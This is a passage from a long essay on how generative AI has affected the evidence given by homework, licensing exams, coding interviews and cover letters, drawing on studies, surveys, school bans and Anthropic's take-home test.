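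*Student (un)achievement since the advent of AI*, a poster about an introductory course at Michigan State University, does compare semesters before and after generative AI. However, it plots homework against the overall course grade, of which homework itself makes up a quarter. The Purdue study has the best series over time, with the same instructor and similar assignments since 2020. It compares exam scores with the Argus score, an estimate of how much AI a student used, and not with homework grades:

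| Spring semester | Average Argus score | Correlation with supervised exam scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

By 2026, students whose homework was flagged as resembling AI's work averaged 61.9% across the three exams, compared with 73.5% for the rest. Students with a single flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, while those with eight or more averaged 54.4%. This doesn't prove that AI use caused the lower scores, because struggling students may be more likely to use a model.

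It is more surprising that the course showed little sign of ChatGPT in spring 2024, more than a year after its release. Part of the later rise may come from Argus, which its developers calibrated on the models available in 2026, so it may have missed code from older ones. But a real delay is also plausible, because a model may be able to do an assignment well before most students get into the habit of asking it to.

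### How many students use AI, and how many cheat?

Surveys also suggest that AI use spread gradually. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024. In a 2025 Higher Education Policy Institute survey of about 1,000 British undergraduates, 88% said they had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Students most often used it to explain concepts, and 18% said they had put AI-generated text directly into their work, so most of this use was not cheating in the usual sense.

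The share of students who admitted to cheating barely changed at first. Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford surveyed American high-school students before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 60% and 70% had long admitted to at least one form of cheating in the previous month, and in 2023 the figure was about the same or slightly lower. Critics of the early school bans cited this as evidence that the alarm was exaggerated.

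A steady cheating rate can hide a large change in what grades mean. The surveys counted a student who copied one answer from a friend the same as a student who had a model do everything. Copying from a friend also helps only as much as the friend knows. If students switch from friends to chatbots, the number of cheaters stays the same while grades become less informative.

The effect on average grades also differs between universities. Chirikov found a large rise in A grades at a university in Texas. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) discusses a study of roughly 36,000 students at an Israeli university. ChatGPT's arrival there raised grades by only 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied on take-home work. Each study covers a single institution, so neither is a good guide to universities in general.

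### Redesigned assessment and what it costs

Since neither markers nor software could reliably tell who had done the work, many universities changed the assessments instead. The simplest change is to bring exams back into a supervised room, where AI is hard to use. However, Scarfe and colleagues note that take-home exams save money and are easier for students with mental-health conditions or caring duties. Supervised exams also can't include a dissertation or a program that takes two weeks to write, so they test a narrower range of skills, although they do so more reliably.

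In a 2020 study by Dendir and Maxwell, summarised in the Brown analysis, scores in two online courses were 13.5 and 18.6 percentage points lower under webcam supervision than in earlier, unsupervised terms. The researchers attributed the drop to less cheating but acknowledged that the stress of being on camera may also have lowered scores.

Oral checks, in which students explain work they have handed in, let instructors keep setting longer assignments. They are also hard to fake, since a student who didn't write the program will struggle to say why it works. The main drawback is the staff time they take. In the Purdue course, which has 13 assignments and 584 students, a ten-minute conversation with each student would take 97 hours per assignment.

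A written quiz about the homework applies the same idea with fewer resources. The computer-science course in *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) let students use AI freely on assignments, then gave them written quizzes on the same material. Students who reported more AI use did neither better nor worse on the quizzes, which the study presents as encouraging. But the published statistics imply a class of only about 14 students, so a correlation would have had to be roughly 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant. The study also relied on students to report their own AI use.

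The University of Sydney has applied the distinction to all its courses since 2025, dividing assessments into two types. "Secure" assessments are supervised, and teachers decide whether students may use AI in them. Students may use AI in "open" assessments, where the university has given up on rules it could not enforce. Open assessments provide little evidence of what a student can do alone, so the university has to rely mostly on secure ones for that evidence.

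Australia's higher-education regulator, TEQSA, had already recommended something similar in *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023). It advised universities to secure assessment at meaningful points across a whole degree and to draw on several kinds of evidence, so that they don't have to secure every essay. This takes much less work than supervising everything. But a university that secures only a few points may discover late that a student has learned little, and a bad day at one of those points does more damage to a student's results.

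Schools and exam boards had faced a slower version of this problem with calculators. Hewlett-Packard began selling the first pocket scientific calculator in 1972, and the College Board first allowed calculators on the SAT, a leading US university admissions test, in 1994. The College Board could wait 22 years because it supervised the exam and could keep calculators out of the room. Calculators also changed slowly, so a rule about them could last for years. By contrast, a university that looked at the Reading results in 2023 and decided that final-year essays were still safe could not have relied on that decision for long. Professional bodies that had moved their exams online faced the same choice about supervision.

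### The bans of September 2026

On 2 September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles restricted AI again, this time with one-year moratoriums. In March, New York had proposed much looser guidelines that left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. After parents protested, chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", as Mills Rodrigo reports. In Los Angeles, the announcement surprised some district officials. Students there aged 13 or over had previously been able to use approved tools after completing a course in digital citizenship (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

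| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students under the ban | nearly 600,000, from preschool to grade 8 | about 378,000, all grades |
| What it covers | generative AI tools for students in school | generative AI on district devices |
| High schools | two 45-minute lessons about AI; supervised pilots for up to 50,000 students | same ban as other grades |
| Period | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |

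New York makes exceptions for students with disabilities, multilingual learners and career programmes such as computer science, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* specifies that teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade.

These bans make homework no more trustworthy than the blocks of 2023 did, because students can still open a chatbot at home. But the officials who announced them mostly had reasons other than protecting grades. Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that children need teachers and human contact, and that they should "wrestle with tough problems on their own". By 2026, the worry that students would learn less was at least as strong as the 2023 worry that AI would make it impossible to tell what they had learned.

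New York's high-school pilots reflect the newer worry about learning. The city says it looked for writing and mathematics tools with which "the student does their own thinking". It allows one of them, the mathematics tutor Edia, in class but not for homework. A group of students, parents, teachers and outside experts is due to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

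## Licensing exams since GPT-4

A licensing exam is usually one of the last checks before a person may practise a profession, and almost everyone who takes one has already trained for years. In most of the United States, would-be lawyers need at least seven years of higher education, including three in law school, before they can sit the bar exam, and about one in five still fail on their first attempt. Language models, which had none of this training, went from failing the exam to passing it in less than three months in early 2023.

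### The bar exam

Most states use the Uniform Bar Examination, which is scored out of 400. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and the other half from six essays and two practical writing tasks. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave the multiple-choice half of a practice exam to GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. It got 50.3% right. Guessing would give 25%, the average candidate gets 68%, and about 60% is enough to pass in many states. The 50.3% came from the best prompt and settings in 107 runs, so it slightly overstates the model's performance.

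Bommarito and Katz also had the model rank its answers. The right one was among its top two choices 71% of the time and its top three 88% of the time, compared with 50% and 75% for guessing. Even when its first choice was wrong, the model often ranked the right answer highly, and they concluded that a model would soon pass. The Volokh Conspiracy (2023), a legal blog, gives their estimate as 0 to 18 months.

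OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*) had already tested it on the whole exam, and they posted their results within a day of the release. GPT-4 scored 297, well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. The notice lag was therefore about zero. But OpenAI had already built GPT-4 when Bommarito and Katz were testing GPT-3.5, so their forecast was about an existing model.

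### The "90th percentile"

OpenAI advertised GPT-4's bar exam score as being in the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace that figure. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. The best lead was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentioned a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". A chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois fits OpenAI's claim, since it puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

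February is an unusual time to take the exam. Most candidates sit it in July, just after law school, and many of those who take it in February have already failed once. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it. Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
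| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row, and the percentile falls because each group is stronger than the one above it. For the last two rows Martínez had no published chart, so he assumed that scores follow a bell curve. He took the average for first-time candidates (287.6) from official data and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. On this curve about 62% of first-time candidates score below 298, the total that OpenAI reported, and about 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. If $F(s)$ is the share who score below $s$, GPT-4's position among those who passed is

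$$\frac{F(298)-F(270)}{1-F(270)} \approx \frac{0.62-0.31}{1-0.31} \approx 0.45$$

Martínez also questioned the essay marks. Official graders train for the job, use a detailed rubric and first practise on a common set of essays to make their marking consistent. Some of the researchers who tested GPT-4 graded its essays themselves, comparing them with examples of good answers from Maryland. This makes the essay percentiles doubtful, but it is unlikely to change the finding that GPT-4 passed. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, a result Martínez replicated, so it needed only 115 on the writing half to pass even in Arizona. By his estimates, 95% of first-time candidates score higher than that.

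The prompt mattered about as much as the comparison group. When Martínez only told GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9% right, which would put it at the 70th percentile of July candidates on that half of the exam. With worked examples and detailed instructions, it got 79.5% right, which would put it at the 95th. A model's percentile therefore depends on both the prompt and the comparison group, though people who quote a single figure often mention neither.

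The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His comparison with July candidates still seems the better one for a claim about test-takers in general. But the dispute doesn't matter for licensing, because states consider only whether a candidate passes.

### Medicine and finance

Models reached the pass mark on the US medical licensing exam at about the same time. Until late 2022, the best models got about half of such questions right. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung et al., 2023) found that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark of roughly 60% on all three parts. A month later, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 beat the pass mark by more than 20 percentage points.

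AI models took somewhat longer to pass the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, a three-level qualification for investment professionals. *Can GPT Models be Financial Analysts?* (Callanan et al., 2023) used mock exams for the first two levels and concluded that ChatGPT would fail both, but that GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing if prompted well. By the end of 2025, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* had reported that six models passed mock versions of all three levels. The best scores were 97.6% on Level I, 94.3% on Level II and 92.0% on the written answers in Level III. Level I is now of little use for comparing the strongest models because their scores are so close to the maximum.

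### Candidates in the hall and candidates at home

People who take these exams in a supervised hall can't use the model, so their scores mean the same thing they did in 2021. A profession may want to test different things if its members now use AI at work, but the reason would be a change in the job rather than a flaw in the exam.

Remote exams are more vulnerable to cheating with AI. During the pandemic, several professional bodies let candidates take exams at home while a supervisor watched through a webcam. A webcam may not show a second device beside the screen, and since 2023 AI models available on such a device have been able to answer many of the questions.

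The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accountancy body, stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams to test centres from March 2026. It makes an exception for countries where it has no centre, and attributes the change to concern about security "as technology evolves", according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards, and ACCA said the rise of AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point", according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026).

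If GPT-4 was the model that broke ACCA's remote exams, ACCA took about two years and eight months to notice, though it may have had private doubts earlier. The largest American school districts reacted to ChatGPT in about a month. ACCA responded more quickly once it had noticed, moving scheduled exams to test centres within about four months. The change was easier because most students already used test centres. Even so, PQ Magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers* reports that some students felt it had come without warning.

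The LSAT, an admissions test for law schools, also moved to in-person testing in August 2026. The evidence that AI prompted this change is weaker than for the earlier exams. Susan Krinsky, an executive at the council that runs the test, announced the change on 11 February 2026 without mentioning AI. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to services in mainland China that helped people cheat on the remote test.

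The council already had signs of trouble in its own data. Krinsky reports in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT* that about 40% of candidates test remotely, but they account for most of the scores that the council holds back for security reasons. A remote candidate is therefore more than one and a half times as likely as one in a test centre to have a score held. A held score doesn't prove cheating, but the difference suggests that remote supervision had weaknesses of its own, which a capable model would make easier to exploit.

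Some remote testing will continue. Krinsky explains in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that candidates can apply to take the LSAT at home if they have certain medical needs or live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre. The council promises live human supervision and stricter security for candidates who test at home.

### What a pass means for a machine

OpenAI used the bar exam to show what a model could do, a purpose the exam's designers had not intended. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), an announcement from Katz's university, called the result proof that AI "can perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". The score does not prove this, even if it is correct.

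The bar exam covers only part of what a lawyer needs. It doesn't test whether a candidate will notice that a client has left out an important fact, or will admit to being out of their depth. Examiners can live with this because people who have learned that much law have usually picked up other skills along the way. Suppose that exam scores and one of these untested skills have a correlation of $\rho$ among law graduates. If a candidate's exam score is $x$ standard deviations above average, the best simple prediction of their skill is

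$$\hat{s} = \rho x$$

standard deviations above average. With $\rho = 0.6$, a candidate who is one standard deviation above average on the exam should be about 0.6 above average on the skill. But $\rho$ describes people who went to law school. A language model learned the law in a completely different way, so it could know all of it and still lack the skill.

Martínez adds that the exam covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and that answering multiple-choice questions isn't part of a lawyer's job. Those criticisms apply to human candidates too. Models also have an advantage that people don't, because people take the exam from memory, while a model trained on a huge amount of text is effectively taking an open-book test. Speed also means something different for a model. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports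 that GPT-4 finished the exam in six minutes, while people have twelve hours.

*Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical study of language models in legal practice, similarly argues that one passing result gives little insight into how a model would handle real legal problems. It also points out that OpenAI disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data, which makes contamination hard to rule out. Bommarito and Katz had tried to reduce that risk by using a practice exam available only for purchase.

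Still, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is why researchers can fit many benchmarks reasonably well with a single number for capability. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5's bar exam score, and it also rose by 40 percentile points on the LSAT and 36 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants. But it did no better than GPT-3.5 on GRE writing. *Caveat Lector* itself calls the bar result "unquestionably impressive", because parts of the exam required memos on complex legal scenarios.

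An exam made for people is better for comparing models with one another than for comparing a model with a lawyer. A fail may also be more informative than a pass. A model that gets half of the basic questions wrong is unfit to give legal advice, however good its other skills are. A model that gets nearly all of them right may or may not be ready, and finding out requires evidence from actual legal work.

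### Supervised practice in Utah

Utah is gathering that kind of evidence in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company and observe the results. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults, including people who have never had a prescription for acne.

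Patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. The system can choose only from approved creams and other topical treatments, and it must refuse or hand over certain cases, such as severe acne or pregnancy. Human review decreases in stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the stages differently:

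| Stage | Nolla's pilot, per ASCO AI in Oncology | Prescribing pilots in general, per the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 patients: a physician approves every prescription before it goes out | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
| 2 | About 500 patients: physicians review prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | Weekly review after the fact |
| 3 | Later patients: weekly review of a sample | Monthly audit of at least 10% |

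To leave the first stage, a system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and refuse every case it should refuse. It stays in that stage until it meets both requirements, however long that takes.

These samples are large enough to catch common errors but not rare ones. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If they find no dangerous prescriptions among those 100, the true rate of dangerous prescriptions could still be as high as 3%, and 600 clean cases would lower that limit to about 0.5%. Under a 10% audit, reviewers would then see only about one in ten of any dangerous prescriptions. This is tolerable for acne creams, where mistakes are rarely serious, but would not be for drugs that can kill.

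Nolla already reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, and its chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that it had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand. But agreement is an imperfect measure, because physicians who see the system's recommendation first may go along with it, and a disagreement can be anything from a matter of taste to a serious mistake.

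An earlier Utah pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, offers a better comparison. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that in the pilot's early data, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and most disagreements carried only mild risk. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* notes that an outside team found potential vulnerabilities when it tried to make the system misbehave. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

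On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, fearing that the AI would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), points out that a physician was still approving every refill.

Utah has since made the test for Doctronic stricter. Originally the system could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 within each group of medications. The old rule would have let a good record on common drugs count as evidence about drugs the system had rarely handled. Bar examiners avoid the same mistake with people by asking equal numbers of questions on each of seven areas of law.

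Utah says it has not licensed an AI. A licensed physician remains the prescriber of record, and the AI company must carry insurance or cover its own liability. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state has in effect given "something that is not human a medical license", according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. In the later stages, a physician's name will appear on prescriptions that no physician saw beforehand. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that federal law may also apply, since a state can't waive federal rules on medical devices.

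One long-term option that Utah has put to its medical board is a "digital residency", a period of monitored practice before an AI system gets its own licence. Doctors train in a similar way, but a company can replace the model inside its product, and the record from the first 100 patients then describes a system that is no longer in use. Another option is to keep checking a system for changes in performance for as long as it treats patients.

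## Coding interviews, take-home tests and cover letters

Employers have more freedom than schools or licensing bodies to change their tests. A company that hires software engineers typically reads applications, may set a programming task for candidates to do at home, and then holds coding interviews. In these interviews, a candidate solves a short programming problem while an interviewer watches and asks questions. The company can drop any of these steps once it stops working, but may not notice that it has, because the good candidates the company turns down work elsewhere.

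### Secret help in remote interviews

In a remote interview, a candidate can type the question into a chatbot and read out the answer. The practice-interview company interviewing.io tested this in an experiment that Business Today (2024) covered in February. According to Mroczka's *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?*, the company recruited experienced engineers who were job hunting and thought they could cheat without getting caught. It told them to rely on ChatGPT instead of their own skill. The interviewers believed the study was about how predictable their decisions were.

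| Type of question | Interviews | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from LeetCode, a website of practice problems | 11 | 73% |
| LeetCode problem with a modification | 9 | 67% |
| Custom question that does not exist online | 12 | 25% |
| Ordinary practice interviews, mostly LeetCode-style | not given | 53% |

No interviewer reported suspecting a candidate of cheating, although the exit survey gave them several chances to do so. They were confident in their decision in 72% of cases, and one thought a candidate was good enough to become an interviewer. When candidates failed because they didn't understand ChatGPT's answer, interviewers blamed lack of practice. The interviews had sound but no video, which made cheating easier to hide. Because there were only 32 interviews, the true rate of suspicion could be as high as 9%, but even then nearly all the cheating would go undetected.

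The pass rates are harder to interpret. Mroczka calls the 73% pass rate on copied questions significantly better than the usual 53%, but it represents only eight passes in 11 interviews. If the true rate were 53%, eight or more candidates would pass about one time in six by luck. The gap between copied and custom questions is less likely to be due to luck, but the company didn't test honest candidates on the same custom questions, so those questions may have been harder for everyone.

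Mroczka advised companies to switch to custom questions immediately, and warned that putting an old problem in a new story was not enough. For example, ChatGPT easily solves a puzzle about finding two numbered birthday cards that add up to 18, which is a famous LeetCode problem in disguise.

Even a new question works only until models improve. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published in January 2026, describes an interview question he wrote in 2023 for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Early Claude models could already solve the company's usual questions, so he based the new one on an obscure problem from his own work that needed more reasoning than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved the second. Anthropic kept using the question because its other live questions were no more resistant to AI.

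### What employers changed

Large companies mostly kept their interview format at first. In September 2025, *The Pulse #146* (Orosz, 2025) published a survey of 63 people who conduct interviews on interviewing.io, most of whom worked at large technology companies. Of the interviewers at those companies, 81% had suspected a candidate of cheating with AI and 31% had caught one, but none said their employer had stopped using LeetCode-style questions. One wrote that their company was "moving slowly, despite numerous incidents of cheating". Meta was the only large company in the survey to have taken company-wide action. It made candidates share their entire screen and turn off background blur, which does not prevent them from using a second device beside the computer.

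Individual interviewers adapted faster than their companies. In a survey of interviewers, 58% of those at the largest firms had changed their questions to make AI less useful. Some at Meta used longer descriptions with complicated set-ups, and some at Microsoft worded questions so that popular chatbots would get them wrong. Others asked what a line of code does, or asked the same question twice to see whether the answer changed. The survey's percentages are only a rough guide to the industry because the respondents also work for a platform that sells interview practice.

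Supervising candidates in person works however good the models get. On 5 June 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast that the company would introduce at least one in-person round, "just to make sure the fundamentals are there", according to LatestLY. A recruiter at one staffing firm told Red Hot Cyber that the share of employers asking for in-person meetings had risen from 5% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. By October 2026 about 70% of employers surveyed by ZipRecruiter had moved their skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). The main drawback is that the company has to pay for flights and hotels and find rooms.

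Other companies decided to let candidates use AI openly. The Australian design company Canva found that AI tools solved its old computer-science questions in seconds, often from a single prompt. In June 2025 it announced that it expected engineering candidates to use them in interviews, as Newton explains in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*. It replaced the old questions with larger, vaguer problems. A candidate might have to build a system for managing take-offs and landings at a busy airport instead of programming a well-known simulation.

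Some of Canva's engineers feared that this would replace rigour with "vibe-coding sessions", in which people accept whatever the AI writes. Newton replies that candidates must still understand the code and take responsibility for it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026), an interviewer who let candidates use any AI assistant reports that about 20% could not explain how their own working solutions worked. Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, told Orosz that he likes to see whether candidates will fix a one-character mistake by hand or keep asking the AI to do it.

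The new format also changes who passes. Canva found that candidates with little experience of AI tools often struggled, even if they could code. Rejecting them is reasonable if the job involves using AI all day, but some of them might have learned the tools in a few weeks.

By 2026 some of the largest employers were combining the two approaches. *A proposal* (2026), a blog post about hiring junior engineers, reports that Meta had made one of its two on-site coding rounds AI-assisted. Digital Today reported in May that Google planned a pilot for the second half of the year in which candidates read existing code, find errors and make it run faster, with help from the company's Gemini model. Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) says the pilot covers junior and mid-level roles on some American teams. Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule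 That Could Transform Job Interviews* quotes Brian Ong, Google's vice-president of recruiting, as saying the aim was to reflect how the company's teams now work.

The trading firm Jane Street has been more cautious. In *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, from November 2026, it says it began trying out new interview rounds for university candidates that summer, some of them using language models. Most of its rounds are still ordinary coding interviews without AI. It wants people with good instincts for building software and doesn't think it needs a language model to find them.

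Rieseberg, a manager at Anthropic, went further in October 2026 and stopped holding coding interviews for his own team. In *Hunger beats tenure* (2026), he writes that small coding problems used to be a weak but useful predictor of success on his teams, and that they no longer are. Claude is now better at them, and his most effective engineers do well at work regardless of how good they are at these tests. His complaint isn't about cheating, and if he is right, supervision wouldn't help, because the interview would accurately measure a skill that no longer matters much. But candidates who failed the interview presumably never joined his teams, so he can't say how they would have done.

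Employers have not settled on one approach to candidates' use of AI. *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) cites a survey by the interview-software company CoderPad in which 34% of hiring leaders said they did not allow AI in interviews and assessments. Anthropic still asks candidates not to use Claude in live interviews or take-home tests unless the company says otherwise.

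Allowing candidates to use AI removes the problem of secret help. But unlike an ordinary interview, the test must then leave room for candidates to do better than the AI would alone. That room can disappear quickly, as it did with one of Anthropic's tests.

### Anthropic's take-home test

In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and was short of performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the specialised chips (accelerators) used for AI. Hume, a lead on the performance team, asked on Twitter for applicants and heard from more promising candidates than the company could interview. He spent two weeks designing a take-home test to sort them.

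The test gave candidates four hours to speed up a program that searched through trees of data on a simulator of an imaginary accelerator chip. The score was the number of clock cycles, the chip's basic time steps, that the program took, so lower was better. The original program did one thing at a time, but the chip had several cores, could apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and could run several different instructions in the same cycle. Candidates first found a bug that Hume had planted, then improved their scores by using more of these features.

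Hume wanted the task to resemble the job without requiring specialised knowledge, and he made it deep enough that even strong candidates would not finish. He let candidates use AI because they would have it at work and because he expected a long task to be too hard for a model to complete alone.

About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance team. It was especially useful for assessing people with little on their résumés. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university, and Anthropic was confident in hiring them because of their scores.

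By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February. This matters less to an employer than to a teacher, who has to grade the whole class. An employer's test fails completely only when a model does as well as the people the employer wants to hire.

Hume tested a version of Claude Opus 4 before its release that May, and it found a better solution than almost all candidates had managed in four hours. The task still had plenty of room for better solutions, so he found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started version 2 there. He removed the multicore work, which Opus 4 had already solved, and added new features to the imaginary chip.

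He also cut the time limit to two hours, because candidates had trouble finding a free four-hour slot, which delayed hiring by weeks. Version 2 depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging and writing a lot of code, so it covered less of the job. The shorter limit probably also favoured the models, since people's remaining advantage was on longer tasks.

Version 2 lasted about six months, until Claude Opus 4.5. Hume again tested a pre-release version of the model, and it reached the pass mark in under an hour. It then stopped, wrongly treating the speed of the chip's memory as ruling out any further gain, a mistake most people also make. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick it had missed. After two hours it matched the best human score for that time, which was set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

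Anthropic also ran the models in a harness, a system that lets a model spend far more computation on a problem. The cycle counts show how much the conditions matter:

| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Opus 4, many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours in the harness | 1,548 |
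| Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

Opus 4.5 needed 24% fewer cycles in the last row than in the casual session. Someone who had tried only the casual session would have concluded that it tied with the best human. Anthropic announced at launch that the model had outscored all human candidates within the two-hour limit, according to a VentureBeat headline carried by Ben's Bites. The two-hour harness result is consistent with that claim. As of January 2026, the best human solution with unlimited time was still well ahead of every model's.

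Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He did not want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. He also thought that if people still had a vital role in the work, they should be able to show it in a test with the tools they would have on the job. Others suggested passing only those who did much better than Claude alone. But candidates typically spent half of the two hours reading the problem, and Claude worked so fast that they would always have been catching up, so their best strategy might have been to let Claude do the work.

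So Hume looked for a harder problem. He based his first attempt on one of the trickiest optimisations he had done at Anthropic, which was to rearrange a grid of data without causing conflicts in the chip's memory. Claude Opus 4.5 found a way round the problem that he had not thought of, by rearranging the entire computation instead of the data. When he changed the task to rule that out, Claude could not find the most efficient solution until he gave it more time to think. Hume concluded that he had chosen badly, because engineers have struggled with this kind of problem for years and Claude had probably learned from many examples of their work.

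For version 3 he gave up on realism and based the test on Zachtronics games, which are programming puzzles with tiny, very restrictive instruction sets. Candidates solve several similar puzzles using as few instructions as possible. He provides no debugging tools, so candidates have to decide whether to build their own, which they can ask an AI to do. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried on it, and his colleagues confirmed that people less familiar with the problem than he was could still outperform the model.

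Early scores on the puzzles matched the quality of candidates' previous work well, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues beat every candidate. But Hume regrets losing the realism and depth of the original test, and writes that realism "may be a luxury we no longer have". The puzzles are useful because models were trained on little like them, but that unfamiliarity also makes them less like the job. A future model that reasons better about unfamiliar problems would remove this advantage too.

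Hume wrote that he was curious how long version 3 would last. Nine months later, on 30 October 2026, TechSpot still described it as the current test but did not mention any newer model attempting it. Anthropic had released several models by then, including Claude Opus 5 in July, so the lack of reports of a model solving it is weak evidence that the puzzles still work.

The notice lag for versions 1 and 2 was negative, because Hume knew each was broken before candidates could use the model that broke it. Few employers can test a model before its release, but any employer can try its own questions on a new model the day it comes out. Doing so would have revealed much of what interviewers at large companies were still finding out in 2025.

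### Why a cover letter used to work

Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement for his coding interview. For now he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and clear thinking, according to TechSpot. But he tells junior engineers to make a working prototype over a weekend, because building things is no longer expensive. If anyone can do that, a prototype is weaker evidence of those qualities, and cover letters lost much of their value for the same reason.

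Economists call such things signals. In the theory that Michael Spence published in 1973, a signal can be informative even if an employer can't check anything in it, as long as it costs weak applicants more than strong ones. Suppose that a letter tailored to a particular job improves an applicant's chances by an amount worth $10. A strong applicant quickly sees how to answer the job advertisement and spends $6 worth of time on the letter. A weak one would need $15 worth, so only the strong applicant writes it. In general the letter separates them if

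$$c_{\text{strong}} < B < c_{\text{weak}}$$

where $B$ is the benefit of sending a letter and $c$ is its cost to each applicant. If a chatbot cuts both costs to 50 cents, both applicants send a tailored letter and the employer learns nothing from it. The same happens if the costs fall only by half, to $3 and $7.50. The letter still costs the weak applicant two and a half times as much, but it is now worth writing for both. Anything that is costly to write can lose its value in this way, including the research papers that academic hiring committees and conferences judge.

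Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the theory on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model rate how well each proposal fitted its job, and measured effort by the time between a freelancer's first click on the job and the application. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged about a minute and a half.

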